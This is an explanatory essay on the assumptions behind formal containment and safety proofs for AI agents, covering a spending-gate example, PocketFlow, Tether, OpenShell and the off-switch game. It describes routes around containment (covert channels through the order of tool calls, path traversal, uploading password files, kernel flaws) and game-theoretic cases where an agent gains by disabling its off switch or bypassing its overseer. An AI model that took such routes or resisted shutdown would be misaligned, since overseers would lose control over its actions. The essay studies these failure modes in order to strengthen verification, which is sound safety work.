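# Assumptions in formal safety and containment proofs for AI systems, and how to audit them

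## What a safety proof establishes and what it assumes

A formal safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system never does some stated thing, written so precisely that a computer can check every step. Building such proofs is called formal verification. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code this way, and researchers now apply the method to the software around AI agents (AI models that take actions such as sending messages, running programs and spending money). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It lists AI-written code and containment measures as things people might verify, but says current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier AI systems themselves.

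An assumption is anything a proof does not establish but that must be true for its conclusion to hold of the real system. Assumptions matter more as proofs become easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) relate how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model translate a software kit into formal language, which led to 16 code changes fixing bugs. With AI doing much of the proving, they argue, the hard part is now choosing the right property, system description and assumptions.

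### The confinement problem

The problem behind containment proofs predates AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on private data. The customer can stop the service from reading other files, but stopping it from passing the private data to the service's owner is harder. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read. The service can also encode data in the customer's bill, because the owner must get a copy. Restricting the bill's format reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but does not eliminate it. Another leak uses what Lampson named a covert channel, a path not intended to carry information. The service varies how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program reads the message from changes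 in the machine's speed.

Total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. His workable version lets the program call the supervisor (roughly, the operating system) if the supervisor can be trusted to block every channel. He doubted there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so for the sake of argument he treated his own examples as a complete list. The completeness of that list is an assumption in the sense above. Containment proofs for AI agents cover more than leaks, since an agent can also delete files or move money, but they too depend on a list that includes every route out of containment.

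### Specification, model, proof and checker

The specification is a precise statement of the property to be proved. The model is the mathematical description of the system that the proof is about (not an AI model). The proof is a chain of logical steps from the definitions to the specification, and a proof checker is a program that checks each step. The deployed system is the software and hardware that run, together with their surroundings.

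In the editor for Lean, a widely used proof checker, a double blue tick appears beside a finished theorem. According to the reference manual, the tick means that the checker's core has accepted a proof of the theorem from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (statements accepted without proof) in the file and its imports. The manual adds that the tick is meaningful only if the formal statement matches what its author intended. Tolmach and Klaus write that no checker can determine whether the model accurately represents the implementation or whether the specification expresses what people want.

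*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses almost the same parts for AI: a world model that describes how the AI's environment responds to its outputs, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. The world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, which is very hard when the environment contains people and markets.

### The conditional form

Every result of this kind has the form "if A1 and A2 and … and An, then S", where the As are assumptions and S is the specification. Some of the assumptions, called hypotheses, are written as "if" clauses in the theorem itself. For example, AI agents wrote a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, one of its main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original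 if the file is smaller than one gigabyte. Readers can see the size limit in the theorem, but not the further assumption that the Lean runtime, the code on which every compiled Lean program depends, works correctly.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, expressed the pattern for software in general as E, S ⊢ R. Facts about the environment (E) and a specification of the machine (S) together entail the requirement (R), which is what the customer wants to happen in the world. For example, lift software can only switch a motor on and off, so whether the car stops level with the floor also depends on facts in E, such as the car rising a further 8 inches after the motor stops.

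A false assumption does not make the theorem false. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, take the case of row-hammer, an attack in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbours. Proofs about software implicitly assume that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. An attacker who uses row-hammer on a verified system refutes nothing, because the theorem is about the model, and in the model the attack cannot occur. The theorem stays true, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to believe that the deployed system is safe. (The system may still be safe, by luck or for some other reason.)

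The same thing happens outside computing hardware. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. Its braking logic may have rested on the premise that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. A plane can slide on a wet runway without its wheels turning, so a correct derivation from that premise led to a dangerous result.

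Murray and van Oorschot, drawing on earlier work, argue that a proof that cannot cover the real system is still useful because it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume*, from the developers of seL4, makes the same case for that small operating-system kernel, whose correctness proof is one of the best known. "Assumptions are not limitations or problems", it says, because an auditor with an exhaustive list of them can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

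### A gate that lets an agent spend $100 a day

Suppose an agent may spend at most $100 a day. Its developers put a small program, the gate, between the agent and the bank. The gate keeps a counter, c, which starts at 0. When the agent asks to pay an amount p, the gate checks whether c + p ≤ 100. If so, it sends the payment and raises c by p. If not, it refuses the payment and leaves c unchanged. It resets c to 0 at midnight.

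The specification is that c never exceeds 100, and the proof is short. At the start, c is 0. A refusal leaves c unchanged, and a reset makes it 0. A payment raises c to c + p, which the gate has already checked is at most 100. So no step can take c above 100, whatever the agent requests. The proof uses no facts about the agent. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does the same for a real agent framework by letting the AI choose any action.

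But the developers wanted a limit on money, and the theorem is about c. To get from one to the other they need at least the following:

- Every payment the agent can cause passes through the gate.
- There is only one counter.
- All amounts are in one currency.
- The clock is right. If it slips back past midnight and crosses it again, the gate resets twice.
- No amount is negative. A "payment" of −$50 lowers c by 50 and makes room for another $50.
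- The gate finishes one request before it starts the next. If c is 60 and two requests for $40 arrive together, both may pass the check before either one changes the counter. The agent has then spent $140, and c may read 100.
- The bank charges what the gate approved and no more.

Now the operator starts a second copy of the gate, with its own counter, to handle more traffic. The agent spends $100 through each copy. The account has lost $200, but each counter reads $100 and nothing has contradicted the proof. With n copies, the real limit is 100n dollars. In Jackson's notation, S still holds, but R has failed because one assumption in E is false.

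Ordinary web infrastructure behaves like this by design. *Local rate limiting*, a manual page for the network gateway kgateway, explains that five copies of the gateway, each with a local limit of 10 requests a second, let through up to 50 a second combined. If the copies share a global limit of 10, they let through up to 10 a second combined.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a published design for agent spending, makes the link between counter and money explicit. Each payment instruction has three amounts: the money the provider actually charges (a), the limit in the instruction (u), and the sum the system reserved beforehand (r). If a ≤ u ≤ r for every instruction, total charges cannot exceed total reservations, which the system keeps within the budget. An engineer can verify u ≤ r in the code, by checking that the system reserves money before it issues an instruction and never lowers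 the reservation. Whether a ≤ u holds depends on the provider. If a provider lets charges exceed a limit by some tolerance, the system has to reserve the limit plus the tolerance. The design also keeps the provider's credentials inside the gate, because an agent that held them could pay without it.

*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and offers a dollar cap that holds under a numbered list of assumptions. One is that the cost estimate for each call is never too low, and another is that the provider honours its cap on output length. A third assumption fails if the provider raises prices mid-session and the operator does not adjust the estimates.

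### Six kinds of assumption

Assumptions differ in how one checks them, and it helps to sort them on that basis.

| Kind | What has to be true | Example from the spending gate |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and tools | The axioms are consistent and the checker accepts only valid proofs | The argument that c ≤ 100 really is valid |
| Specification | The formal property is the one people wanted | "A day" means a calendar day, so $200 in the two minutes around midnight is acceptable |
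| Model | The mathematical description matches the software | The real gate handles one request at a time |
| Surroundings and hardware | Everything beneath and around the software works as expected | The clock is right and the bank charges the approved amount |
| The AI | The AI lacks certain abilities, or behaves in certain ways | The agent cannot steal the bank password |
| The people | Operators, overseers and users do their part | Nobody starts a second gate or gives the agent a company card |

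These categories can overlap. For example, starting a second gate is a human action that also makes the model wrong. Murray and van Oorschot instead classify assumptions by who has control: conditions the operator can enforce, expectations about what attackers can do, and hypotheses about the world, such as that hardware performs to its specification.

Logic and proof tools rarely fail, but it does happen. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When given an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. These results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's core was not at fault, and the list of axioms behind the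 "proof" included an extra one that added the compiler to the trusted base (the parts that the guarantee depends on but nobody has proved correct). The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about their proof to worry about hardware and low-level code first.

Specifications can be hard even for experts to understand. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. They also describe a fault in the model behind a later seL4 proof, which was meant to show that separate partitions of a machine could not pass information to each other. The model left out one piece of processor state that the kernel never used. The real kernel did not clear that state when switching between programs, so two programs could conceivably have used it to communicate.

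The best recent test of the code surrounding a verified program is lean-zip. An AI agent attacked it with more than 105 million runs on generated inputs (kirancodes.me) and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent found one in the Lean runtime, which the maintainers of Lean (2026) fixed in version 4.29.1. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. Both faults lay outside what the proofs covered, though this evidence comes from a single ordinary program.

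### Vacuous truth

A statement is vacuous if it is true only because the case it covers never arises. For example, "Every negative payment above $500 carries two signatures" is true only because no such payment exists.

Vacuous theorems are easy to produce by accident. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean. The system was given the deliberately wrong step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the "if" clause is never true and the false claim becomes provable.

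Assumptions that each look reasonable alone can have the same effect together. Suppose the gate's developers assume that every payment passes through the gate, and also that the bank takes its monthly fee, which counts as a payment, directly from the account. No deployment satisfies both assumptions, and one can prove from them that the agent never spends a cent. Van Lamsweerde's version of the conditional form therefore also requires all the statements on the "if" side to be consistent with each other.

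### Four things to do with an assumption

The most thorough response to an assumption is to discharge it, which means replacing it with a proof. The seL4 developers once had to trust the compiler that turns their source code into machine code. They now verify the compiler's output instead, on the processor types their newer tools support and with the right compiler settings. But they point out that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and people have to validate these by other means.

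One can also state the assumption and test it. The theorem in *TrustBound* (2026), which deals with payments initiated by AI agents, does not cover the monetary rules of the spending ledger. The ledger rejects negative amounts, fractions and numbers too large for its database before it writes anything. The developers tested it with invalid budgets, restarts, and the largest and smallest permitted numbers. Such tests check only some of the possible cases, so they leave more doubt than a proof would.

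Assumptions that are true today but may be false next month need monitoring. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposes that designers look for the weakest assumptions about the environment that still guarantee the specification, and choose ones that the system can check efficiently while it runs. Its example is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also warns that designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time, and calls for world models that people can audit or monitor during operation. However, monitoring can reveal a false assumption too late to prevent harm. In the spending gate example, comparing c with the bank statement every evening would reveal the second gate only after the $200 had been spent.

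The last option is to redesign the system so that it no longer needs the assumption. If all copies of the gate reserve money from one shared ledger, the number of copies no longer matters, although the ledger must handle reservations one at a time. Similarly, in *Token Budgets*, an operator who treats every reservation as final, with no refunds, can drop one of the numbered assumptions but gets a looser bound. Redesign can be more restrictive than this. The seL4 proof about information flow requires the operator to switch off device interrupts, the signals from hardware that make the processor pause its current work, and Murray and van Oorschot call this a severe restriction for many users.

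Assumptions that remain after all this belong in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the same definition to frontier AI, where a formal proof can be one piece of the evidence.

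## Listing the assumptions of a containment proof

Papers rarely list all of a proof's assumptions in one place. An auditor may find some in the theorem, others in a paragraph about deployment and the rest in the limitations section. Moon and Varshney's containment proof is a useful example because the theorem is short and the paper states most of its assumptions.

Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, an agent framework of roughly 100 lines. An agent framework is the software that carries out an AI model's choices, for example by opening files or calling tools. A PocketFlow program is a graph of steps, and the framework moves from one step to the next along the edge whose label matches the chosen action. They modelled this loop in Dafny, a language in which programmers write code together with conditions that a verifier checks, and then compiled the verified version to Python. The agent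 may read only files under a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take only a set number of steps.

### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

In the Dafny code, the AI is a method with no body. Its declaration gives the result type, Action, which has four variants. The verifier has no other information about the result, so a proof has to work for every value of that type. This is called havoc semantics. The same proof covers an honest AI, a deceptive one, one controlled by an attacker and a random number generator.

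An action here is only a request from the AI, and a boundary event is what the containment layer does in response, such as opening a file. If the AI asks for a forbidden file, the layer refuses, and the refusal counts as an event with no effect. The policy, written Π, is a condition on the state before the step (s), the action (a), the event (e) and the state afterwards (s′). For the spending gate, a request for $500 would be an action, and sending the money would be an event. A policy can rule out sending the money but not the request, because the AI may ask for anything.

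A policy about events is also stronger than the earlier theorem about the gate's counter, c ≤ 100. That theorem would still hold for a gate that sent payments without counting them, but a theorem about events would not, because each payment is an event whether or not the gate counts it.

### The theorem and its proof

The proof compares an abstract machine, which is a short description of permitted behaviour, with a concrete machine, which describes the steps of PocketFlow's loop. Both take the same actions. A state relation matches the states of one machine with those of the other, and an event relation does the same for events.

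Suppose, for illustration, that the spending gate had an abstract machine that counts in dollars and a concrete machine that counts in cents. The state relation would match 60 dollars with 6,000 cents, and the event relation would match "pay $40" with "send 4,000 cents". Let Πₘ be the policy for the abstract machine and Πᵢ the policy for the concrete one. The concrete machine refines the abstract machine if three conditions hold:

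- R1: The two starting states match.
- R2: Whenever two states match and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action, so that the two events match and the two new states match.
- R3: For any such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies Πₘ, then the concrete step satisfies Πᵢ.

In the example, R3 means that a payment within the $100 limit is also within the limit of 10,000 cents.

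The theorem has two main premises. A1 is that the abstract machine satisfies Πₘ at every step, whatever actions it receives. A2 is that the concrete machine refines the abstract one. The conclusion is that the concrete machine satisfies Πᵢ at every step, whichever AI chooses the actions.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps in an arbitrary run of the concrete machine. By R1, the starting states match. If the states match just before step n and the concrete machine takes that step on some action, then by R2 there is an abstract step on the same action after which the states match again. Repeating this builds an abstract run with exactly the actions the AI chose. A1 covers every abstract run, so each abstract step satisfies Πₘ, and by R3 each concrete step then satisfies Πᵢ. The argument uses no fact about how the AI picks its actions.

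For PocketFlow, Dafny checks proofs of both A1 and A2, so Moon and Varshney have discharged these two premises. One further hypothesis is easy to overlook. Both machines must be total, which means that some next step exists for every state and action. The paper defines a run as an infinite sequence of steps. A machine that emitted a forbidden event and then stopped for good would have no infinite runs, so a theorem about all its runs would be vacuous. Totality excludes this case. (The Dafny version of the theorem is about finite runs and doesn't have the problem.)

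### From the concrete machine to the deployed system

The concrete machine is still a mathematical description. A corollary connects it to the running software by stating that if every effect the deployed system has on the outside world is represented by a concrete event, then every such effect satisfies Πᵢ.

Moon and Varshney need a condition here that they call effect exclusivity, which requires every outside effect available to the agent to pass through the containment layer's action interface and be represented by a modelled event. Either requirement can fail on its own. In the spending gate example, a stolen bank password would let payments bypass the gate, and if the bank overcharged, the modelled event would show the wrong amount.

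Taken literally, the corollary requires only that each effect correspond to something in the concrete machine's set of events. That set can include events the machine never emits, such as forbidden reads, so the deployed system could perform a forbidden read and meet the condition while violating the policy. For the corollary to follow, each effect has to correspond to an event that the concrete machine emits at that point in the run, which means the Python program has to behave as the concrete machine does. Moon and Varshney acknowledge in their limitations section that the theorem establishes safety relative to the concrete machine and not the running Python. The concrete machine leaves out concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware.

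### The full list

An auditor can build the list by asking what each symbol in the conclusion stands for in the deployed system, and then which programs have to work correctly for the proof to count. For PocketFlow, this gives:

- Effect exclusivity. The agent cannot affect anything outside except through the verified loop. Direct Python calls or open network access would make this false.
- Conformance. The compiled program behaves as the concrete machine does, including when several things happen at once.
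- The policy. Πᵢ expresses what people wanted.
- The operator's settings. The theorem holds for any workspace folder, allowlist and step limit, including careless ones. If the operator sets the workspace to "/", the top folder on a Unix system, the agent may read every file.
- The state and event relations. They connect the abstract rules to the real program.
- The code that produces typed actions. A parser turns the AI's raw text into a value of type Action, and a small piece of connecting code hands this value to the verified loop. The proof starts only after that. If a malformed response could make the parser run code, the agent could act without ever issuing an action.
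- The Dafny verifier and compiler. The verifier accepts only valid proofs, and the compiler translates the verified code faithfully into Python.
- Python itself, the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware.

The AI, its training and its prompts are not on the list.

The rule about file reads shows why the policy belongs on the list of assumptions. The Dafny code checks this rule by passing the file path and the workspace folder to a function called StartsWith. If the function only compares text, as its name suggests, it accepts the path "/work/../etc/passwd" for the workspace "/work". But ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads out of the workspace to the system's list of users. Unless other code simplifies paths first, the agent could read that file even though the theorem is true.

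Moon and Varshney count the relations as part of the trusted base, but the theorem mentions them only in its premises, so once Dafny has checked A1 and A2, a bad choice of relations cannot make the conclusion about Πᵢ false. The relations still matter to anyone who learns the policy by reading the abstract machine, because they determine what its rules mean for the real program. In one generated specification, for example, the field for tool calls holds the documents the agent has read, and a reader who didn't know this would misunderstand the guarantee.

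### Which failures the checker can detect

According to Moon and Varshney, a safety failure in deployment can have three sources: a refinement proof that fails, an outside effect that bypasses the modelled events, and a policy that does not capture the intended safety property. Dafny rejects a failed refinement proof, but it can't detect a bypass or an inadequate policy, because no checker can determine whether the model or the specification is right.

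These three sources leave out mistakes in the tools. A bug in the Dafny compiler could turn a correctly verified program into unsafe Python. As a partial check, Moon and Varshney ran the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. That is some evidence that the compiler worked. It is no evidence of effect exclusivity, because an effect that bypassed the loop would not appear in the loop's records. (They also tested the specifications, which AI models had written, and found that their tests could miss a vacuous rule.)

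### Whether the guarantee depends on the AI's capability

In the abstract for their conference presentation, Moon and Varshney describe the guarantee as "invariant to model capability over the modeled typed action boundary". They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost. The invariance claim describes the theorem correctly, because the type Action contains the same values whichever AI is connected, and the proof covers all of them. A more intelligent AI may choose better among these values but cannot add any. Methods that rely on the AI's own behaviour don't have this property. For instance, monitoring an AI's written reasoning works only if the reasoning reflects what the AI is doing.

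However, the claim covers only the modelled boundary. Suppose a developer writes a tool that runs any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and puts it on the allowlist. The agent can now delete files or contact a server by calling this tool, and the event "called the shell tool" satisfies the policy. If the deleted files count as effects outside the model, effect exclusivity is false; if they count as part of the permitted event, the policy permits nearly everything. The proof still passes either way. Moon and Varshney likewise write that a general shell command "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", and conclude that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's author chooses. For coding agents this is a severe restriction, since much of their work is running shell commands.

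Even with a narrow interface, effect exclusivity itself probably depends on the AI's capability. Read strictly, the assumption means that no route around the containment layer exists. This does not depend on the AI, but it is probably false of most systems that run on an ordinary operating system. Moon and Varshney themselves cite Copy Fail, a flaw that lay in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let a user gain higher privileges. Read loosely, the assumption means that this agent cannot find and use any such route. That may well be true, but it depends on the agent's skill, since a more skilled agent could find a kernel flaw that a weaker one would miss. The operator could therefore make the assumption false just by switching to a new AI model, even if the containment layer stayed the same.

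An agent still needs some way to reach the flaw. If it can only choose among four kinds of action, it can't send the kernel arbitrary instructions, and would first have to exploit a fault in the parser or in one of the permitted tools. A narrow interface therefore strengthens the theorem and also makes effect exclusivity more likely to be true.

A more capable agent may also be able to do more with the actions that the policy permits. For example, it could satisfy Πᵢ at every step and still encode private data in the order in which it calls permitted tools, much like the covert channels that Lampson described.

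Moon and Varshney reply that sandboxing must cover what the proof does not. A sandbox restricts which files, network connections and operating-system functions the whole agent process can use. The verified layer prevents forbidden events at the interface, and the sandbox limits the damage if something gets past that layer. They also recommend reviewing the parser and the connecting code.

This is good advice, but it limits what one can claim for the deployed system. Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by the strength of the guarantee they can give. They rate containment verification as "universal" and sandboxing as only "empirical", meaning it rests on a finite number of tests. If effect exclusivity depends on the sandbox, the guarantee for the deployed system is no stronger than the evidence for the sandbox. They answer that the remaining doubt is about ordinary deterministic code, which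 engineers can audit and repair however capable the AI becomes. That seems better than relying on the AI's motives. But a repair prevents harm only if somebody finds the flaw before the agent does, and a more capable agent will find it sooner.

### Tether: allowing shell commands and tracing their effects

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shell problem without narrowing the interface. It lets the agent propose any shell command and examines the command's effects before they become permanent. Each command first runs in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so the real files do not change. Meanwhile, a tracer records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system), and a proxy holds back its network requests. Tether translates these records into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload, and a monitor written in Lean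 checks whether the policy permits them. If it does, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests; otherwise, it discards both.

The monitor also keeps a label for each file. In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub. The agent then copies a company's confidential server inventory into the report, and the inventory's "Sensitive" label carries over to the report. When the agent repeats the original upload command, the monitor blocks it. A monitor that checked each command separately could not distinguish the two uploads, because the commands are identical.

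Sistla and colleagues prove general facts about the policy language, for example that adding a permissive rule cannot override an existing prohibition. They also prove seven invariants (properties that remain true throughout a run) for one policy with 24 rules, including that data labelled "Secret" never leaves the local network. The proofs cover every starting state and every finite sequence of permitted abstract actions. As in PocketFlow, they assume nothing about the AI's behaviour. A single Lean definition is both the specification and the running monitor, so this part of Tether needs no refinement proof.

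The list of things to trust is longer below that level and includes the operating-system kernel, the tracer, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. The memory error found during the attack on lean-zip was in the Lean runtime.

The most important item is the translation from system calls to abstract actions, which Sistla and colleagues call the semantic contract. If the translation misses a copy, the label does not follow the data, and the monitor may allow an upload that the policy forbids. They tested the translation but did not prove it correct. A program generated chains of file operations whose correct labels were known in advance, carried out each chain with randomly chosen Linux mechanisms, and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones. They also had an AI agent try to defeat the whole system, and it succeeded in 40% of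 attempts against an early version, which had gaps such as failing to account for hard links (additional names for the same file). After repairs, the success rate fell to zero over three versions. But the test excluded any command that another AI model judged to be outside Tether's scope, so it provides little evidence about routes that Tether does not model.

The same caution applies to the main experiment, which replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). A run was in scope only if every action happened in the foreground and had a meaning that Tether could model. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging content, which no formal monitor can do. For example, an agent might put malicious code in a file it is allowed to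 edit. They also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so it may perform worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Tether relies on the policy's author to label files and to list blocked and approved hosts. Unlabelled files count as public by default, so the theorem about secret data does not cover them. The list of blocked hosts is empty by default, and the list of approved hosts is a wildcard that matches every host. Two of the seven invariants therefore restrict nothing until someone edits these lists.

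A label can also be too weak. The abridged policy that Sistla and colleagues print gives the label "Internal" to /etc/shadow, where Linux stores scrambled passwords. The rules let "Internal" data go to any host not on the blocked list. Unless one of the omitted rules gives this file a stricter label, an agent under the default settings could upload it without violating any of the seven invariants.

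### OpenShell: comparing two sets of permissions

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open runtime for AI agents, comes with a policy prover that checks only whether the permissions in a policy stay within a boundary set by the operator. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, the prover either proves that they do or identifies a concrete action that exceeds the boundary. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents this check as a way to reason about permission changes in long-running agents.

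*Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a design note for the project, defines the check as a search for an action x that the candidate policy allows and the maximum policy does not. Six variables describe an action: the program, the host, the port, the network layer, the method and the path. Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true, searches for x. Suppose the maximum policy lets the program curl fetch data from GitHub, and the candidate also lets it send data there. Z3 would return "curl sends data to GitHub" as a counterexample. If Z3 shows that no such x exists, the candidate allows nothing beyond the maximum. Separate code first converts the policies into a standard form, so an auditor has to add both this code and Z3 to the trusted base.

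The check is dependable only if the solver can always reach an answer. Comparing policies written in Cedar, an existing policy language, is decidable, so an algorithm can settle every case. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this as one reason for moving OpenShell's policies to Cedar.

A successful check shows that one policy is no more permissive than another, but not that OpenShell enforces either of them. Enforcement depends on controls in the operating-system kernel and on a supervisor, a program outside the agent's workload that checks the agent's network requests. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists four enforcement layers: network, file system, process and provider credentials. The policy check would give the same result even if one of these layers were faulty.

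The operator also has to choose a sensible maximum. NVIDIA warns that the agent could leak workspace content, credentials or conversation history to any permitted network destination.

The check also considers one action at a time. Sistla and colleagues' OpenShell policy for their inventory example lets the agent read the data folder, write to a scratch folder and upload to GitHub. Each permission is reasonable for the task, but together they let the agent copy the inventory into the report and upload it. A maximum policy with the same three permissions would approve this candidate, and the proof would be correct. *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, by the developer zredlined, lists reasoning across several sandboxes and agents as a planned extension.

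| System | What the proof establishes | Left to the operating system and tools | Left to the policy author or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow | Every modelled event obeys the policy, for any sequence of typed actions | Effect exclusivity, the parser, Python, Dafny | The rules, their settings and a narrow choice of tools |
| Tether | Seven invariants hold for every permitted sequence of abstract actions | Tracing, translation into abstract actions, the disposable file layer, the proxy, Lean | The rules, file labels and host lists |
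| OpenShell's prover | A policy allows no single modelled action beyond the operator's maximum | Kernel controls, the supervisor, conversion of policies, Z3 | The maximum policy, and harm from combinations of permitted actions |

"Formally verified" therefore means something different for each system. The proofs could complement each other. For example, an operator could use an OpenShell-style comparison to review changes to a verified framework's permissions. But all three systems need some form of effect exclusivity. Sistla and colleagues include it in their threat model, where the attacker can issue any command and knows the whole policy but cannot bypass or alter the monitor. They also exclude attacks on the kernel. Using several such systems together would not remove this assumption. If they all ran on the same Linux kernel, a single kernel flaw could defeat all of them.

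## Assumptions about how the AI and its overseers behave

The containment proofs for PocketFlow and Tether hold regardless of what the AI chooses to do. Other theorems are about what the AI will choose, for example that it will let people switch it off. These theorems require assumptions about the AI's goals and beliefs, and often about the judgement of its overseers.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent considering an action worth U to a human. The agent aims to maximise value for the human but does not know U. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either permit it (U) or press the off switch (0).

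Suppose the human knows U and is rational, so she permits the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U if U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human vetoes the action in the bad cases.

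This result depends on at least four assumptions:

- The agent's only goal is value for the human, and its beliefs about that value are sound.
- The agent is unsure whether the action is good.
- The human knows U and decides rationally.
- The human's decision is the only further evidence about U that the agent can get.

Now suppose the human decides wrongly at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth 3.2, and an agent that cares only about the human's interests does best by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

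In this example, vetoing good actions reduces the value of waiting twice as much as permitting bad ones at the same rate. If the human vetoes good actions at rate f and permits bad ones at rate g, waiting is worth 8 − 8f − 4g, and it beats acting only if 2f + g is below 1. An overly cautious overseer who permits no bad actions but vetoes 60% of the good ones therefore gives the agent a reason to bypass oversight, whereas one who approves everything leaves the agent indifferent.

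The agent's confidence also matters. If the agent assigns probability p to the action being good, waiting is better only when e is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that an agent that is certain has a reason to defer to a human only if that human never errs. Agents usually become more confident as they learn, so an operator's judgement may be good enough today but not next year. Designers could keep the agent artificially unsure, but the same paper shows that an agent with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants produces less value. It is also unclear how many real systems have this kind of uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026)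 conjectures that agents normally have settled goals.

An auditor has to distinguish the agent's estimate of the error rate e, which affects whether it defers, from the real e, which affects whether deferring benefits anyone. Measuring the real rate requires cases where people agree on the right answer because, as *The Veto Variable* points out, behaviour alone does not reveal both what a person wants and how rational that person is.

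Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed more specifically that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake and that the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

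The human may also be rational but poorly informed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an agent who each have information the other lacks, and finds that the agent may disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, suppose an agent maintains a company's servers. The agent knows whether an update is minor or major, and the human knows whether the server is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and the human sees only that the agent is waiting.

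| | Old server | New server |
|---|---|---|
| Minor update | +10 | −1 |
| Major update | −20 | +20 |

If the agent always waits, the human's best policy is to permit updates only on new servers, and the average result is 4.75. If the agent installs minor updates without asking and waits only for major ones, the average is 7.25. So the better policy bypasses a rational human half the time. If the agent could tell her which kind of update it had, always waiting would average 7.5 and would be best again. In this case, honest communication can replace the assumption that the human knows U.

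The fourth assumption is also fragile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information about U might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### A sign error in the agent's values

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when the agent's model of human preferences is wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader theory behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a person's goals from the person's behaviour. In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the agent what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, giving the agent the formula 2 + 52θ instead.

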